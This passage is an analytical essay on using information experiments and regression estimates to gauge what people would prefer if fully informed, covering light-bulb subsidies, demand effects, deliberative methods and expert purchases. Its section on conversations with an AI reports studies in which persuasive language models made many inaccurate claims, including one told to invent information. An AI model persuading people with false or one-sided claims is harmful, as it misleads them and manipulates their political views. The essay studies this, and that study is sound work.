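The remaining possible explanation for the small shifts is fixed values. Kuziemko and colleagues note that their results fit an earlier suggestion that views on redistribution have stable cultural roots. But as the foreign aid example illustrated, a person's policy preferences can change while her values stay fixed, because fixed values hold only the weights in the formula constant and her beliefs can still change. Fixed values would explain the small shifts only if they were so strong that none of the facts mattered, and none of these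 experiments measured values in a way that would show this.

### Light bulbs and informed choices as a measure of welfare

Economists sometimes treat what people choose after receiving information as evidence of what is good for them. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this to judge whether governments should subsidize efficient light bulbs or ban inefficient ones. At the time, American shoppers mostly chose between traditional incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent bulbs, which use a quarter of the electricity and last about eight times as long. Many still bought incandescents, perhaps because they disliked fluorescent light or did not realize how much money they could save.

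The online experiment had 1,533 participants from a panel designed to represent the country. Each received a 10-dollar shopping budget, and most made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at varying prices. These choices show how much more a person would pay for the fluorescent bulb. Someone who chooses it when both packages cost 4 dollars, but switches when the incandescents are a dollar cheaper, values it at about 50 cents more than the incandescents.

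Next, the informed group learned that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including the price of bulbs and electricity. They had to type in the difference, and 89 percent eventually got it right. The control group read about trends in national bulb sales and the number of bulbs in buildings. Everyone then made another 15 choices. For people who had made both sets, a computer picked one of the 30 choices and the organizers carried it out, so a careless answer could cost a participant real money.

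The information raised the average extra amount participants would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30, from $2.90. When both packages cost the same, 77 percent of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The rest still chose incandescents, even though they had just been shown that the fluorescent bulb would save them $40.

To turn these choices into a measure of welfare, Allcott and Taubinsky write $v$ for the true extra value of the fluorescent bulb to a buyer, $b$ for the amount by which she undervalues it, and $p$ for its extra price. An uninformed buyer chooses it if:

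$$v - b > p$$

The first set of choices reveals $v - b$. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information is a "pure nudge", meaning that it informs everyone who lacked the facts, draws full attention to energy costs and has no other effect. Under that assumption, the second set reveals $v$, so the difference between the two sets is $b$. When a person's choices with and without the information conflict, Allcott and Taubinsky treat only the informed choices as evidence of her welfare.

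This is a small-scale full-information theory, except that it assumes the buyer's preference after a one-step idealization, $P(K_0 + f)$, is their informed preference, $P(K^*)$, as far as energy costs are concerned. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach and treat it as an approximation.

This kind of test can fail if people don't absorb the information. At the end of the experiment, only about 30 percent of the informed group gave a correct estimate of the savings. The effect on these people was 34 percent larger than the average, so the average may understate the fact's effect on people who absorb it. Informed buyers may also make other mistakes, such as giving too little weight to savings that arrive a few cents at a time, even after seeing the total.

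One-sided information could mislead buyers too, just as hearing only the costs of a health program can mislead a voter. To check, Allcott and Taubinsky also told part of the informed group that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. The effect was 35 cents smaller in this group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, adding drawbacks didn't undo the effect of the original information. But the group heard only two drawbacks, and the margin of error allows for a difference of more than a dollar.

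Allcott and Taubinsky then calculated what a subsidy would achieve. Each additional dollar of subsidy persuades some buyers to switch. For every package sold, the gain is the share of buyers who switch, multiplied by the sum of their apparent valuation of the fluorescent bulb and the amount by which they undervalue it. The first dollar persuades 12.6 percent of buyers, who on average think the bulb is worth 50 cents less than the incandescents but undervalue it by 2.11 dollars:

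$$0.126 \times (-0.50 + 2.11) \approx 0.20 \text{ dollars}$$

If the subsidy rises from 3 to 4 dollars, the additional people who switch dislike the fluorescent bulb much more than those who switch for less. They value it at 3.50 dollars less than the alternative but undervalue it by only 1.77 dollars, so switching makes them worse off even after correcting for the undervaluation. The best subsidy is therefore 3 dollars.

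A ban forces everyone to switch, including the 4 percent of buyers who preferred incandescents at every price in the experiment. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that these people value the fluorescent bulb at 15 dollars less than the incandescent. Under that assumption, their losses outweigh everyone else's gains, and the ban costs 44 cents per package overall. If the second set of choices still understates the fluorescent bulb's value to buyers, and people undervalue it by at least 69 percent more than the experiment indicates, the ban does more good than harm.

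By contrast, information had no detectable effect in a test in four home improvement stores. Researchers used a tablet to show randomly chosen shoppers the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. Among the 794 customers who then bought a suitable bulb, the information raised the fluorescent bulb's share by only 0.4 percentage points. A coupon worth about 63 cents a bulb raised it by about 10 percentage points, so shoppers were willing to switch for a better price. They may already have read the stores' displays about energy use, or they may have forgotten the figures when faced with hundreds of packages.

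Shoppers' valuations can change even when market share doesn't. A shopper who at first values the fluorescent bulb at 6 dollars less than the incandescent, and later at only 4 dollars less, still buys the incandescent. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the average valuation could easily have risen by 2 dollars in the stores with no effect on market share. A model that predicts "no change" could therefore be right about purchases but miss a change in how much people value the bulbs.

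### Typical effect sizes and the no-change baseline

Haaland and colleagues report that information typically changes attitudes and behavior much less than it changes beliefs, and that studies often find no effect on the main outcome even when beliefs have clearly changed. Their review gives examples rather than an average across all studies.

Some of the loss occurs before preferences are involved, because people don't fully adopt the figure they read. Researchers measure this with a learning rate, which is the share of the gap between a person's earlier belief and the new figure that the information causes her to close. A rate of 0 means no influence and 1 means complete acceptance. Researchers subtract the change in the control group's beliefs, since people may think harder or correct a typo when they answer the same question a second time. In the studies Haaland and colleagues list, the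 learning rate was 0.18 for expectations about house prices after people saw past price growth, and 0.39 for expectations about inflation after they saw a professional forecast.

Roth and Wohlfart (2020) measured how much a professional forecast changed people's estimates of recession risk, and how much those estimates changed their spending plans. Participants who read a forecast moved their estimates 32 percent of the way toward it on average, a learning rate of 0.32. Someone who thought the risk was 30 percent and read a forecast of 10 percent would lower her estimate by 6.4 points, to about 24 percent. The study also found that a 10-point rise in perceived risk lowered people's planned growth in spending by 13 percent of a standard deviation. If the response is symmetrical, her 6.4-point fall would raise her planned growth in spending by about 8 percent of a standard deviation, an effect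 that only a large study could detect.

Haaland and colleagues recommend that experiments be large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 15 percent of a standard deviation, which takes at least 700 people per group. This planning target suggests how large an effect researchers expect, though it is not an average of past results. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size is 7.5 percentage points. By the same conversion, the inequality presentation moved support for a higher minimum wage by about 7 percent of a standard deviation and support for a higher estate tax by about 95 percent of one.

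Always predicting no change will therefore be nearly right much of the time. A model is more accurate than this baseline only if its predicted shift has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true shift.

The measured effect for the minimum wage was about 3 points, so a prediction of 7 points in the right direction would be less accurate than a prediction of no change. A model that correctly predicts the direction of each effect can still do worse than this baseline if it regularly overestimates the size.

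The no-change baseline is badly wrong about the estate tax, and one such error can dominate a score. On the three yes-or-no policy questions in the inequality table, its average error is 14.7 points. A crude model that predicts a 12-point rise on every question does worse on the minimum wage and on taxes for millionaires, but its average error is lower, at 13.1 points, solely because it is closer on the estate tax. That lower error doesn't show that the model can tell which facts have large effects, since it predicts the same rise for all of them. A test has to check whether a model's largest predictions are for the facts with the largest effects, as well as measure its average error.

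Sampling error makes predictions of small effects even harder to score. Suppose a fact raises support from 50 to 53 percent, and researchers test it with 700 people in each group. Their measurement will typically miss the true effect of 3 points by about 2.7 points. A model that correctly predicts 3 points will therefore be farther from the measured result than the no-change baseline in about 29 percent of such experiments.

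## When a measured shift counts as a step of idealization

An experiment can measure a shift precisely and still reveal little about idealization. Suppose a voter reads that foreign aid makes up about 1 percent of the budget and no longer answers that the government spends too much on it. The figure may have changed her mind, or she may be giving the answer she thinks the researchers want. Either way, the informed group's answers differ from the control group's, and a language model that predicts the difference counts as accurate.

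If the model only has to predict what people will answer, the measured shift is the right answer key, meaning the result against which researchers score the prediction. To serve as the answer key for a one-step idealization, the shift must meet stricter conditions:

- The information is true and bears on the choice.
- The person believes it and understands it.
- It changes her preference through its content, and not through the way the researchers present it.
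- The change lasts for as long as she remembers the information.
- She still endorses the change when she learns how it came about.

Researchers can check whether a fact is true before the experiment. They can't judge its relevance by the size of the shift, because an irrelevant picture can also shift people's preferences. They need a separate argument that the fact bears on the choice.

### Answers that aim to please

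Participants who guess what a study is for may give the answer they think the researchers want, which economists call a demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated bounds on this effect by deliberately hinting at the answer they wanted. For example, they told some participants that they expected them to give away more money than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less. If the accidental hints in an ordinary experiment are weaker than these open ones, the average answer participants would give without any hints lies between the averages of the two groups.

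The same reasoning sets limits on an average treatment effect. Let $\bar{Y}^{+}$ be a group's mean answer when the researchers announce that they expect higher answers, and $\bar{Y}^{-}$ its mean when they announce that they expect lower ones. Then:

$$\bar{Y}^{-}_{\text{informed}} - \bar{Y}^{+}_{\text{control}} \;\le\; \text{ATE} \;\le\; \bar{Y}^{+}_{\text{informed}} - \bar{Y}^{-}_{\text{control}}$$

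In the invented foreign-aid experiment, 42 percent of the informed group and 60 percent of the control group answered "too much". If open hints move each group by 2 points in either direction, the true effect lies between −22 points (40 − 62) and −14 points (44 − 58). The fact therefore clearly lowers the share answering "too much", even if every respondent is trying to be helpful.

De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people online. On average, the two opposite hints produced answers 0.13 standard deviations apart. When the researchers instead told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less than usual, the gap grew to 0.6. Even the smaller gap matters here, because information experiments often look for effects of about 0.15.

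The evidence on political opinions is more reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) reran five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. One experiment describes a welfare recipient as either unlucky or lazy and then measures support for restricting welfare. Telling a random subset of participants what the researchers expected to find did not make the effects larger. Some participants were also offered 25 cents for answers that fit the hypothesis. This changed the effects in some of the experiments, but not detectably on average.

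One reason may be that participants weren't reading closely. Many could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after the researchers had stated it. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses the political scientist Gaurav Sood's objection that demand effects look harmless only because of this inattention. If he is right, the same inattention also keeps some participants from taking in the facts.

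More recent work mostly agrees that demand effects are small. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers 2,254 participants. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imagined a dishonest researcher who pushes the two groups in opposite directions. They found that this could not erase or reverse a real effect, but could create an apparent effect where the true one was zero. This matters for facts that change beliefs but not preferences, because a small demand effect could be mistaken for a small shift in preferences. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

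Haaland and colleagues list several such designs. Researchers can ask participants to donate real money to a political cause, so that responding just to be polite costs them money. They can also hide the purpose of the information, for instance by asking participants to proofread it or by presenting it as feedback on whether an earlier guess earned a bonus.

### Attention without information

A sentence about the aid budget also makes people think about foreign aid. If that alone changes their answers, the experiment has measured priming, the effect of drawing attention to a topic. Asking both groups about their beliefs beforehand helps, because then everyone has thought about the topic.

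A stronger remedy is to give the control group information too. In the recession study by Roth and Wohlfart, participants read professional forecasts, some more pessimistic than others. Everyone had thought about recessions and read an expert's number, so the difference between the groups came mostly from which number they read.

This design changes the quantity that the experiment measures. If one group learns $f$ and the other learns $g$, comparing them gives:

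$$P(K_0 + f) - P(K_0 + g)$$

The one-step idealization is $P(K_0 + f) - P(K_0)$, so the measured shift matches it only if $g$ has no effect of its own. The aid budget has only one true figure, so giving the control group a different one would mean deceiving it. The control group could instead read a true fact about aid that has no bearing on whether to cut it, such as the year an aid agency opened. Comparing this group with a third group that reads nothing would then show how much attention to aid shifts preferences by itself.

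Someone who has just read "1 percent" may give a low number in reply to the next question, whatever it is about. Haaland and colleagues suggest either showing some participants an irrelevant number to see whether it has the same effect, or asking for answers in words.

People also draw conclusions that the researchers did not intend. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, information about inflation also changed people's expectations about economic growth. Whether this matters for idealization depends on whether the conclusion is true. A woman who learns that a health program is cheap may infer that its doctors are bad. If the doctors are good, she has gained one true belief and one false one, and her shift does not come simply from knowing more. Researchers could tell both groups how good the doctors are, though every extra fact takes some attention away from the main one.

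### Distrust and party labels

Some of the people who read a fact don't believe it. Suppose that 60 percent of the informed group believe the aid figure and that the share of them who answer "too much" falls by 30 points, while the doubters don't change at all. The average shift is then:

$$0.6 \times (-30) + 0.4 \times 0 = -18$$

A model that predicts a shift of −18 is right about how people respond to the sentence. But the shift was −30 among those who accepted the fact, which is closer to what an idealization is supposed to capture. The researchers still cannot simply assign −30 to everybody, because people who distrust official figures may also care about different things and might have moved less if they had believed this figure.

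The source of a fact affects how many people believe it. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment by Korlyakova (2021) in which people revised their beliefs about ethnic discrimination more when the information came from experts than when it came from ordinary people. They recommend asking participants at the end how credible they found the information. They also note that figures far from what people expect can seem less credible. This is a problem because people have the most to learn from those figures.

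A familiar name can also influence people who accept every number. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people the same small declines in unemployment and inflation, in questions that mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 ("got worse") to 100 ("got better"), people rated the same figures about 5 to 10 points lower when the question named the party they opposed. An experiment that attributes its fact to a politician would have the same problem, and would need to vary the politician to measure it.

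### Changes that fade

Most shifts shrink with time. In the recession study, the learning rate fell from 0.32 to 0.13 within two weeks, and in the house price study it fell from 0.18 to 0.13 within two months. Haaland and colleagues say that most follow-ups take place one to eight weeks after the original survey.

A follow-up can also deal with demand effects if participants don't recognize it as one. Haaland and Roth had a market research company send out its usual generic invitation. The second survey had a different consent form and began with questions about demographics, such as age and income, and then unrelated issues before the question that mattered. A participant who doesn't connect the two surveys has no reason to repeat an answer to please the researchers. The study must start with a larger sample, since some people never return. If 30 percent drop out, a study that needs 700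 people per group at the end has to start with 1,000.

A faded shift is harder to interpret. A voter who has forgotten the aid figure is no longer informed, so her return to her old answer doesn't count against the original shift. If she remembers the figure but has still gone back to her old answer, the first response looks more like a passing reaction, although she may also have weighed the figure against other things she knows. The follow-up should therefore test whether people remember the fact.

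The people who remember the figure and those who forgot it aren't randomized groups, because people with good memories differ in other ways. A better design would be to randomly give half of the informed group a reminder of the figure and the other half an unrelated fact about aid. If the shift comes back only in the reminded half, forgetting probably explains most of the fading.

### Whether people stand by the change

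Once the experiment is over, researchers can explain the experiment to the informed group and ask the question again. In the estate tax experiment, a slide with a mansion and an argument about fairness raised support far more than four dry sentences about who pays. A participant who hears this might decide that the picture should not have influenced her, and lower her support again. Or she might say that the argument was good and that she is glad to have read it. Researchers need her answer to tell these two reactions apart, because the group averages don't distinguish them.

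Her endorsement is weaker evidence than her rejection would be. People like to appear consistent, so some will defend an answer simply because they gave it. A process can also change someone so thoroughly that she approves of the change afterward, as in Carlsmith's example of the novel that turns its readers into egoists. But if she rejects the change, it is hard to argue that it brought her closer to what she really wants.

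### How much an average can hide

Suppose an experiment passes all these checks, and 40 percent of the control group support a policy compared with 50 percent of the informed group. As in the foreign-aid experiment, the difference is only the net change, but the two percentages limit how many people can have moved each way.

Each person belongs to one of four types. Let $s$ be the share who support the policy with or without the fact, $u$ the share whom the fact moves toward support, $d$ the share whom it moves away, and $n$ the share who don't support the policy either way. The control group's supporters are those who always support the policy and those whom the fact would have put off. The informed group's supporters are those who always support it and those whom the fact won over:

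$$s + d = 0.40 \qquad s + u = 0.50 \qquad s + u + d + n = 1$$

There are four unknowns and three equations, so the data leave one quantity free. Writing everything in terms of $s$ gives:

$$u = 0.50 - s \qquad d = 0.40 - s \qquad n = 0.10 + s$$

No share can be negative, so $s$ can be anything from 0 to 0.40. Between 10 and 50 percent of people may have moved toward support, and between 0 and 40 percent away from it.

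| Always support | Moved toward | Moved away | Never support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

All three rows produce exactly the same experimental result. In the first, the fact changes one answer in ten, and in the last it changes nine in ten. For any support levels $p_0$ in the control group and $p_1$ in the informed group, the share who moved toward support satisfies:

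$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

The share who moved away is then $u - (p_1 - p_0)$. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of $p_0$ and $p_1$ but does not narrow the range between the limits.

Dividing people into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half the participants belong to a party in which the fact raises support from 70 to 95 percent, and the other half to a party in which it lowers support from 10 to 5 percent. The overall figures are still 40 and 50 percent. But the fact moved between 25 and 30 percent of the first party toward support, and at most 5 percent of the second. Over the whole sample, between 12.5 and 17.5 percent moved toward support and between 2.5 and 7.5 percent moved away. The limits are tight because each party is nearly unanimous once informed, so few of its members can have moved against its overall shift.

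### Asking the same person twice

The obvious way to measure individual shifts is to ask each person before and after they receive the information, which also makes the estimate of the average shift more precise. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64 percent of the variance in the second, so 700 people give about as precise an estimate as 1,900 people asked only afterward.

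Researchers used to avoid the design because the first question might influence the second answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found little sign of this and recommended the design "whenever possible". *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticizes their conclusion for resting on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. Many later researchers have cited the 2021 paper as their only justification for using the design.

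A bigger problem for anyone interested in individuals is that people don't answer the same question the same way twice. Suppose nobody's opinion of a policy changes, but on each occasion one person in ten ticks the wrong box. The share whose answer appears to change is:

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

A control group that answers twice reveals how much of this noise there is. On a 100-point scale, let the changes in the control group have a standard deviation of 14 points and those in the informed group a standard deviation of 18. If the noise is the same in both groups and unrelated to the shifts, the true shifts have a variance of:

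$$18^2 - 14^2 = 128$$

This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the fact affected different people quite differently. But only 128/324, or about 40 percent, of the variance in the informed group's changes reflects real differences between people's shifts. If the average shift is 5 points and one woman's answer rose by 25, only about 8 of the 20 points above the average are likely to be real, so the best estimate of her shift is 13 points (assuming that shifts and noise both follow bell curves). Any test of whether a model can predict one person's shift has to compare the prediction with a measurement this noisy.

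### Conversations with an AI

Language models can now supply the information as well as predict its effect. A conversation with an AI can give a person dozens of facts that address her own reasons, so it might be a larger step of idealization than any single sentence. But it can be much less clear that the conversation meets the conditions for a valid answer key.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the AI then argued against it using facts. The effects in the two experiments were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. But the researchers had introduced the AI as neutral, so participants might have deferred to it because they thought it was impartial. Or they might simply have enjoyed a patient and friendly conversation.

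In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with 1,290 people, changing one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and began at about 80.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
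| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the original, and it lost about two thirds of the effect. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still matter somewhat. In a second study with 903 people, the original procedure lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. Participants who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Part of that drop is probably the noise described above, since the study admitted only people who had rated their belief at 50 or more, and some of them had rated it higher than they usually would.

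This is fairly good evidence that the conversations worked through their content. People who distrusted AI moved less, but still by about 11 points. In the version where participants knew the AI's aim, knowing it did not lead them to resist the persuasion. This also bears on endorsement, though not resisting a change isn't the same as approving of it afterward. However, the new studies measured only beliefs, and only right after the conversation, so they don't show whether someone who stops believing that a vaccine is part of a plot then decides to take it.

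In politics, an AI can argue for either side, and its claims are less reliable. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and which strategy to use. Telling it to rely on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

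Hackenburg and colleagues also rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were mostly accurate, but the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when instructed to use facts, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive setups, a model made about 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate, so a typical participant received six or seven inaccurate claims.

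These models seem to have been persuasive because of how much apparent evidence they gave people, not because some of it was false. When the researchers told one model to invent its information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. For a given total number of claims, there was also no sign that conversations with more false ones changed people's views more. So we can't infer from the size of a shift whether the evidence behind it was true.

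A shift caused by a false claim is not a step of idealization. If the woman judging the health program hears a false claim $x$, her new preference, $P(K_0 + x)$, is that of someone with a new false belief, and full-information theories require her to have no false beliefs. This holds even if the claim moves her toward her informed preference. Suppose an AI falsely tells her that the program has halved cancer deaths, and her support rises from 50 to 70, the level of her informed preference. Her support is now at the correct level, but her reason for it is one she would give up as soon as she learned the truth. A model that predicted the rise would only have predicted how she responds to being misled.

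Conversations that mix true and false claims are harder to judge because the total shift doesn't show which claims caused it. Researchers could have the AI's claims checked before participants see them, or correct the false ones afterward and measure again. If a participant's support rises by 10 points during a conversation and falls by 4 after the corrections, the remaining 6 points are a better candidate for a step of idealization.

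Even a perfectly accurate AI could lead her away from her informed preference if it argued for only one side, just as an opponent of the program could by telling her only about its costs.

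## Estimates of informed public opinion and the deliberative polls that test them

A single fact, or even a long conversation with an AI, leaves people far from fully informed. In the 1990s, political scientists tried to estimate how the public would think and vote if it knew far more about politics, without teaching anyone anything. They assumed that less informed people, if they learned more, would think what well-informed people of a similar background already think. Other researchers invited random samples of citizens to spend a weekend learning about an issue and then asked for their opinions again. Their results can be used to check the estimates.

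### How the regression method works

The method needs a survey that records people's opinions, personal characteristics and political knowledge. Suppose researchers survey 500 people with lower incomes and 500 with higher incomes about the public health program, and give them all a short quiz.

| Group | Passed the quiz | Support among those who passed | Support among those who failed | Support in the whole group |
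|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower incomes | 150 of 500 | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| Higher incomes | 350 of 500 | 40% | 50% | 43% |

Today, 51 percent of the sample supports the program. To estimate informed support, the researchers assume that everyone would answer like the people in their own income group who passed. Support would be 80 percent in the lower-income half of the sample and 40 percent in the higher-income half, or 60 percent overall. Polling only the people who passed would give 52 percent, because 350 of those 500 people have higher incomes.

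Real surveys record many characteristics, and sorting people by all of them would leave only a handful in each cell, so researchers fit a regression instead. Let $k_i$ be person $i$'s knowledge, from 0 for none to 1 for the highest score, and let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be a list of their characteristics. The political scientist Larry Bartels used a model of this kind in *Uninformed votes* (1996):

$$\Pr(Y_i = 1) = \Phi\big(k_i\,\mathbf{x}_i'\boldsymbol\beta^{I} + (1-k_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i'\boldsymbol\beta^{U}\big)$$

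The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $\boldsymbol\beta^{I}$ describe how income, race, age and so on relate to the opinions of fully informed people, and $\boldsymbol\beta^{U}$ does the same for people who know nothing. For someone halfway up the knowledge scale, the model averages the two. Once a computer has found the weights that fit the survey best, the researchers set everybody's knowledge to 1 and average the predictions:

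$$\hat{p}^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\big(\mathbf{x}_i'\boldsymbol\beta^{I}\big)$$

The model has two sets of weights because knowledge can move different groups in opposite directions. In the example, among people with lower incomes, those who passed are 30 points more supportive than those who failed, while among people with higher incomes they are 10 points less supportive. A model with one effect for everybody would estimate a rise of 10 points, which is the wrong direction for the higher-income half of the sample. Bartels considered such a model "unduly restrictive", in a passage quoted in a student's reading notes, *bartles 1996 uninformed votes* (2008).

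### What the estimates found

Bartels was testing two reasons for thinking that public ignorance does little harm. One is that voters use shortcuts. For example, the political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that Mexican American voters could reasonably judge Gerald Ford by his attempt to eat a tamale without taking off the cornhusk. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels replies that nobody knows whether the slip was an accurate sign of how Ford would treat their concerns compared with his rival, Ronald Reagan. The other reason is that voters' mistakes may cancel out, so that the country elects the same president it would with full information.

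He applied the method to the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the model's estimate of what it would be if that voter were fully informed, so shortcuts did not fully replace knowledge. Many of these differences canceled out across voters, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

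The invented survey shows how both figures can come from the same data. Full information would move 350 lower-income people up by 30 points and 150 higher-income people down by 10. People move 12 points on average, but total support rises by only 9.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the same idea to policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. He argues that polls often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because public knowledge is modest and unevenly spread across social groups. In a 2003 book, he found an average gap of 6.5 points between measured and estimated informed opinion. The correction quite often changed which side had the majority, and it changed collective opinion on nearly half of the questions about governance. If his estimates are right, the no-change baseline is off by that average gap,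 a larger error than it would make for many of the single facts researchers have tested.

Later studies have applied the method to other countries and periods. *Why information matters in politics* describes an analysis of two Danish elections by Hansen (2009), who estimated that doubling voters' knowledge would in one case have almost doubled support for the Conservatives. It also describes Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), who found that the estimated effects of information in the United States had shrunk over time, both on party preference and on issues such as immigration and gun laws. He takes this as a sign of a "post-truth era", but the estimates would also shrink if less informed people had come to agree with better informed ones for good reasons. The method measures the difference between these two groups at one moment, so it can't be used to determine why that difference grows or shrinks.

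### Well-informed people may differ in other ways

The estimates depend on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who know more would, without that knowledge, have the same opinions as those who know less. In the lower-income half of the invented survey, 80 percent of the people who passed the quiz support the health program. They may support it because they know how well it works, or they may have grown up in families that talked about politics and public service, and picked up the facts and the opinion separately. The survey results would be the same in either case. But in the second case, teaching the other 350 people the facts would not change their opinions, and informed support in this half of the sample would stay at 59 percent instead of rising to 80.

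With $Y_i(1)$ again standing for person $i$'s answer with the information, the survey shows its average only for people who already have the information. The method uses that average for everyone else with the same characteristics:

$$E[\,Y_i(1) \mid \mathbf{x}_i,\, k_i = 0\,] = E[\,Y_i(1) \mid \mathbf{x}_i,\, k_i = 1\,]$$

Nothing in the data can confirm this equation, because the left side describes answers that nobody has given.

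Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by recording more characteristics, such as party loyalty, which might differ between informed and uninformed people of the same age and income. But knowledge may also lead some people to change parties, and a model that holds party constant will miss that part of the effect of knowledge.

Bryan Caplan's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who found the pattern of Althaus's results suspicious. The estimated informed public is more favorable to free markets and more opposed to government services, but also more supportive of taxation. Caplan, an economist whose own results resemble Althaus's, isn't troubled by this. The combination could be sensible (someone worried about a deficit might want lower spending and higher taxes), or it could reflect the sort of people who follow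 politics. The regression alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Another difficulty is that a quiz on politics measures general knowledge rather than knowledge of a particular policy. Someone can know how long a senator's term lasts and still believe that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget. Gilens's randomized experiment avoided both problems by giving people policy-specific facts, but it could cover only a few.

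### What pharmacists buy when they have a headache

For some choices, experts offer a better standard than people who do well on a quiz. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin on its website for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same active ingredient, dose and directions, for $1.99. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) uses experts' own purchases to examine whether shoppers who pay the higher price are getting something they value or making a mistake.

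"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" matched records of American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey that asked shoppers to name the active ingredients in branded headache remedies. The average respondent got 59 percent right, registered nurses 85 percent and pharmacists 89 percent. The average household bought the store brand 74 percent of the time, and pharmacists bought it 91 percent of the time. After adjustments for income and other characteristics, shoppers who could name every ingredient were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than shoppers who could name none.

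The comparison relies on an assumption much like the one behind the political estimates. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand's true benefit, including any comfort in a familiar name, is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers. If so, the difference in their choices shows how far uninformed shoppers misjudge that benefit. But pharmacists might choose differently because they are thriftier than other people or get free samples at work.

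Bronnenberg and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. They compared shoppers at the same chain, in the same market and quarter, choosing between products with matching physical attributes. They also compared physicians with lawyers, who have a similar social position but know less about drugs than nurses do. Occupation still had an effect among experts who no longer had a job, and so no longer got samples or discounts. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and thought store brands just as safe, education and occupation made little difference, which suggests that they had mattered mainly because of what people knew.

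Their results for salt, sugar and baking soda are perhaps the most convincing. Chefs bought store brands of these 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper, but health care workers were no more likely than others to do so. If pharmacists bought cheap aspirin because they were thrifty, they should have bought cheap salt too. The split by expertise was not perfect, since chefs also bought more store-brand headache remedies.

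Being a chef lowered the chance of buying the national brand by only about 2 percent on average across 241 categories of food and drink, and was estimated to raise it in 93 of them. This makes the aspirin result more credible, because the method doesn't always lead to the conclusion that buying the brand is a mistake.

An expert's choice also reflects more than facts. Bronnenberg and colleagues note that they can't separate two advantages pharmacists have, knowing which facts matter and knowing how to decide with them. They cite Cox, Coney and Ruppe (1983), who told consumers that branded and store painkillers had similar active ingredients and found no discernible effect on what they chose. That result is compatible with the findings on pharmacists, because a pharmacist's training is a much larger idealization than hearing one fact once, and it improves reasoning as well as information.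 Learning a fact can also change the thing being judged. If people's headaches go away faster because they trust Bayer, telling them the truth could leave them worse off.

The assumption of equal benefit is fairly safe for aspirin, because nearly everyone who takes it wants the headache to stop, but much less safe for public policy. Even if a hospital economist knows more about the health program than anyone else, a voter who cares more about low taxes could learn everything the economist knows and still disagree.

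### A weekend of briefings and discussion

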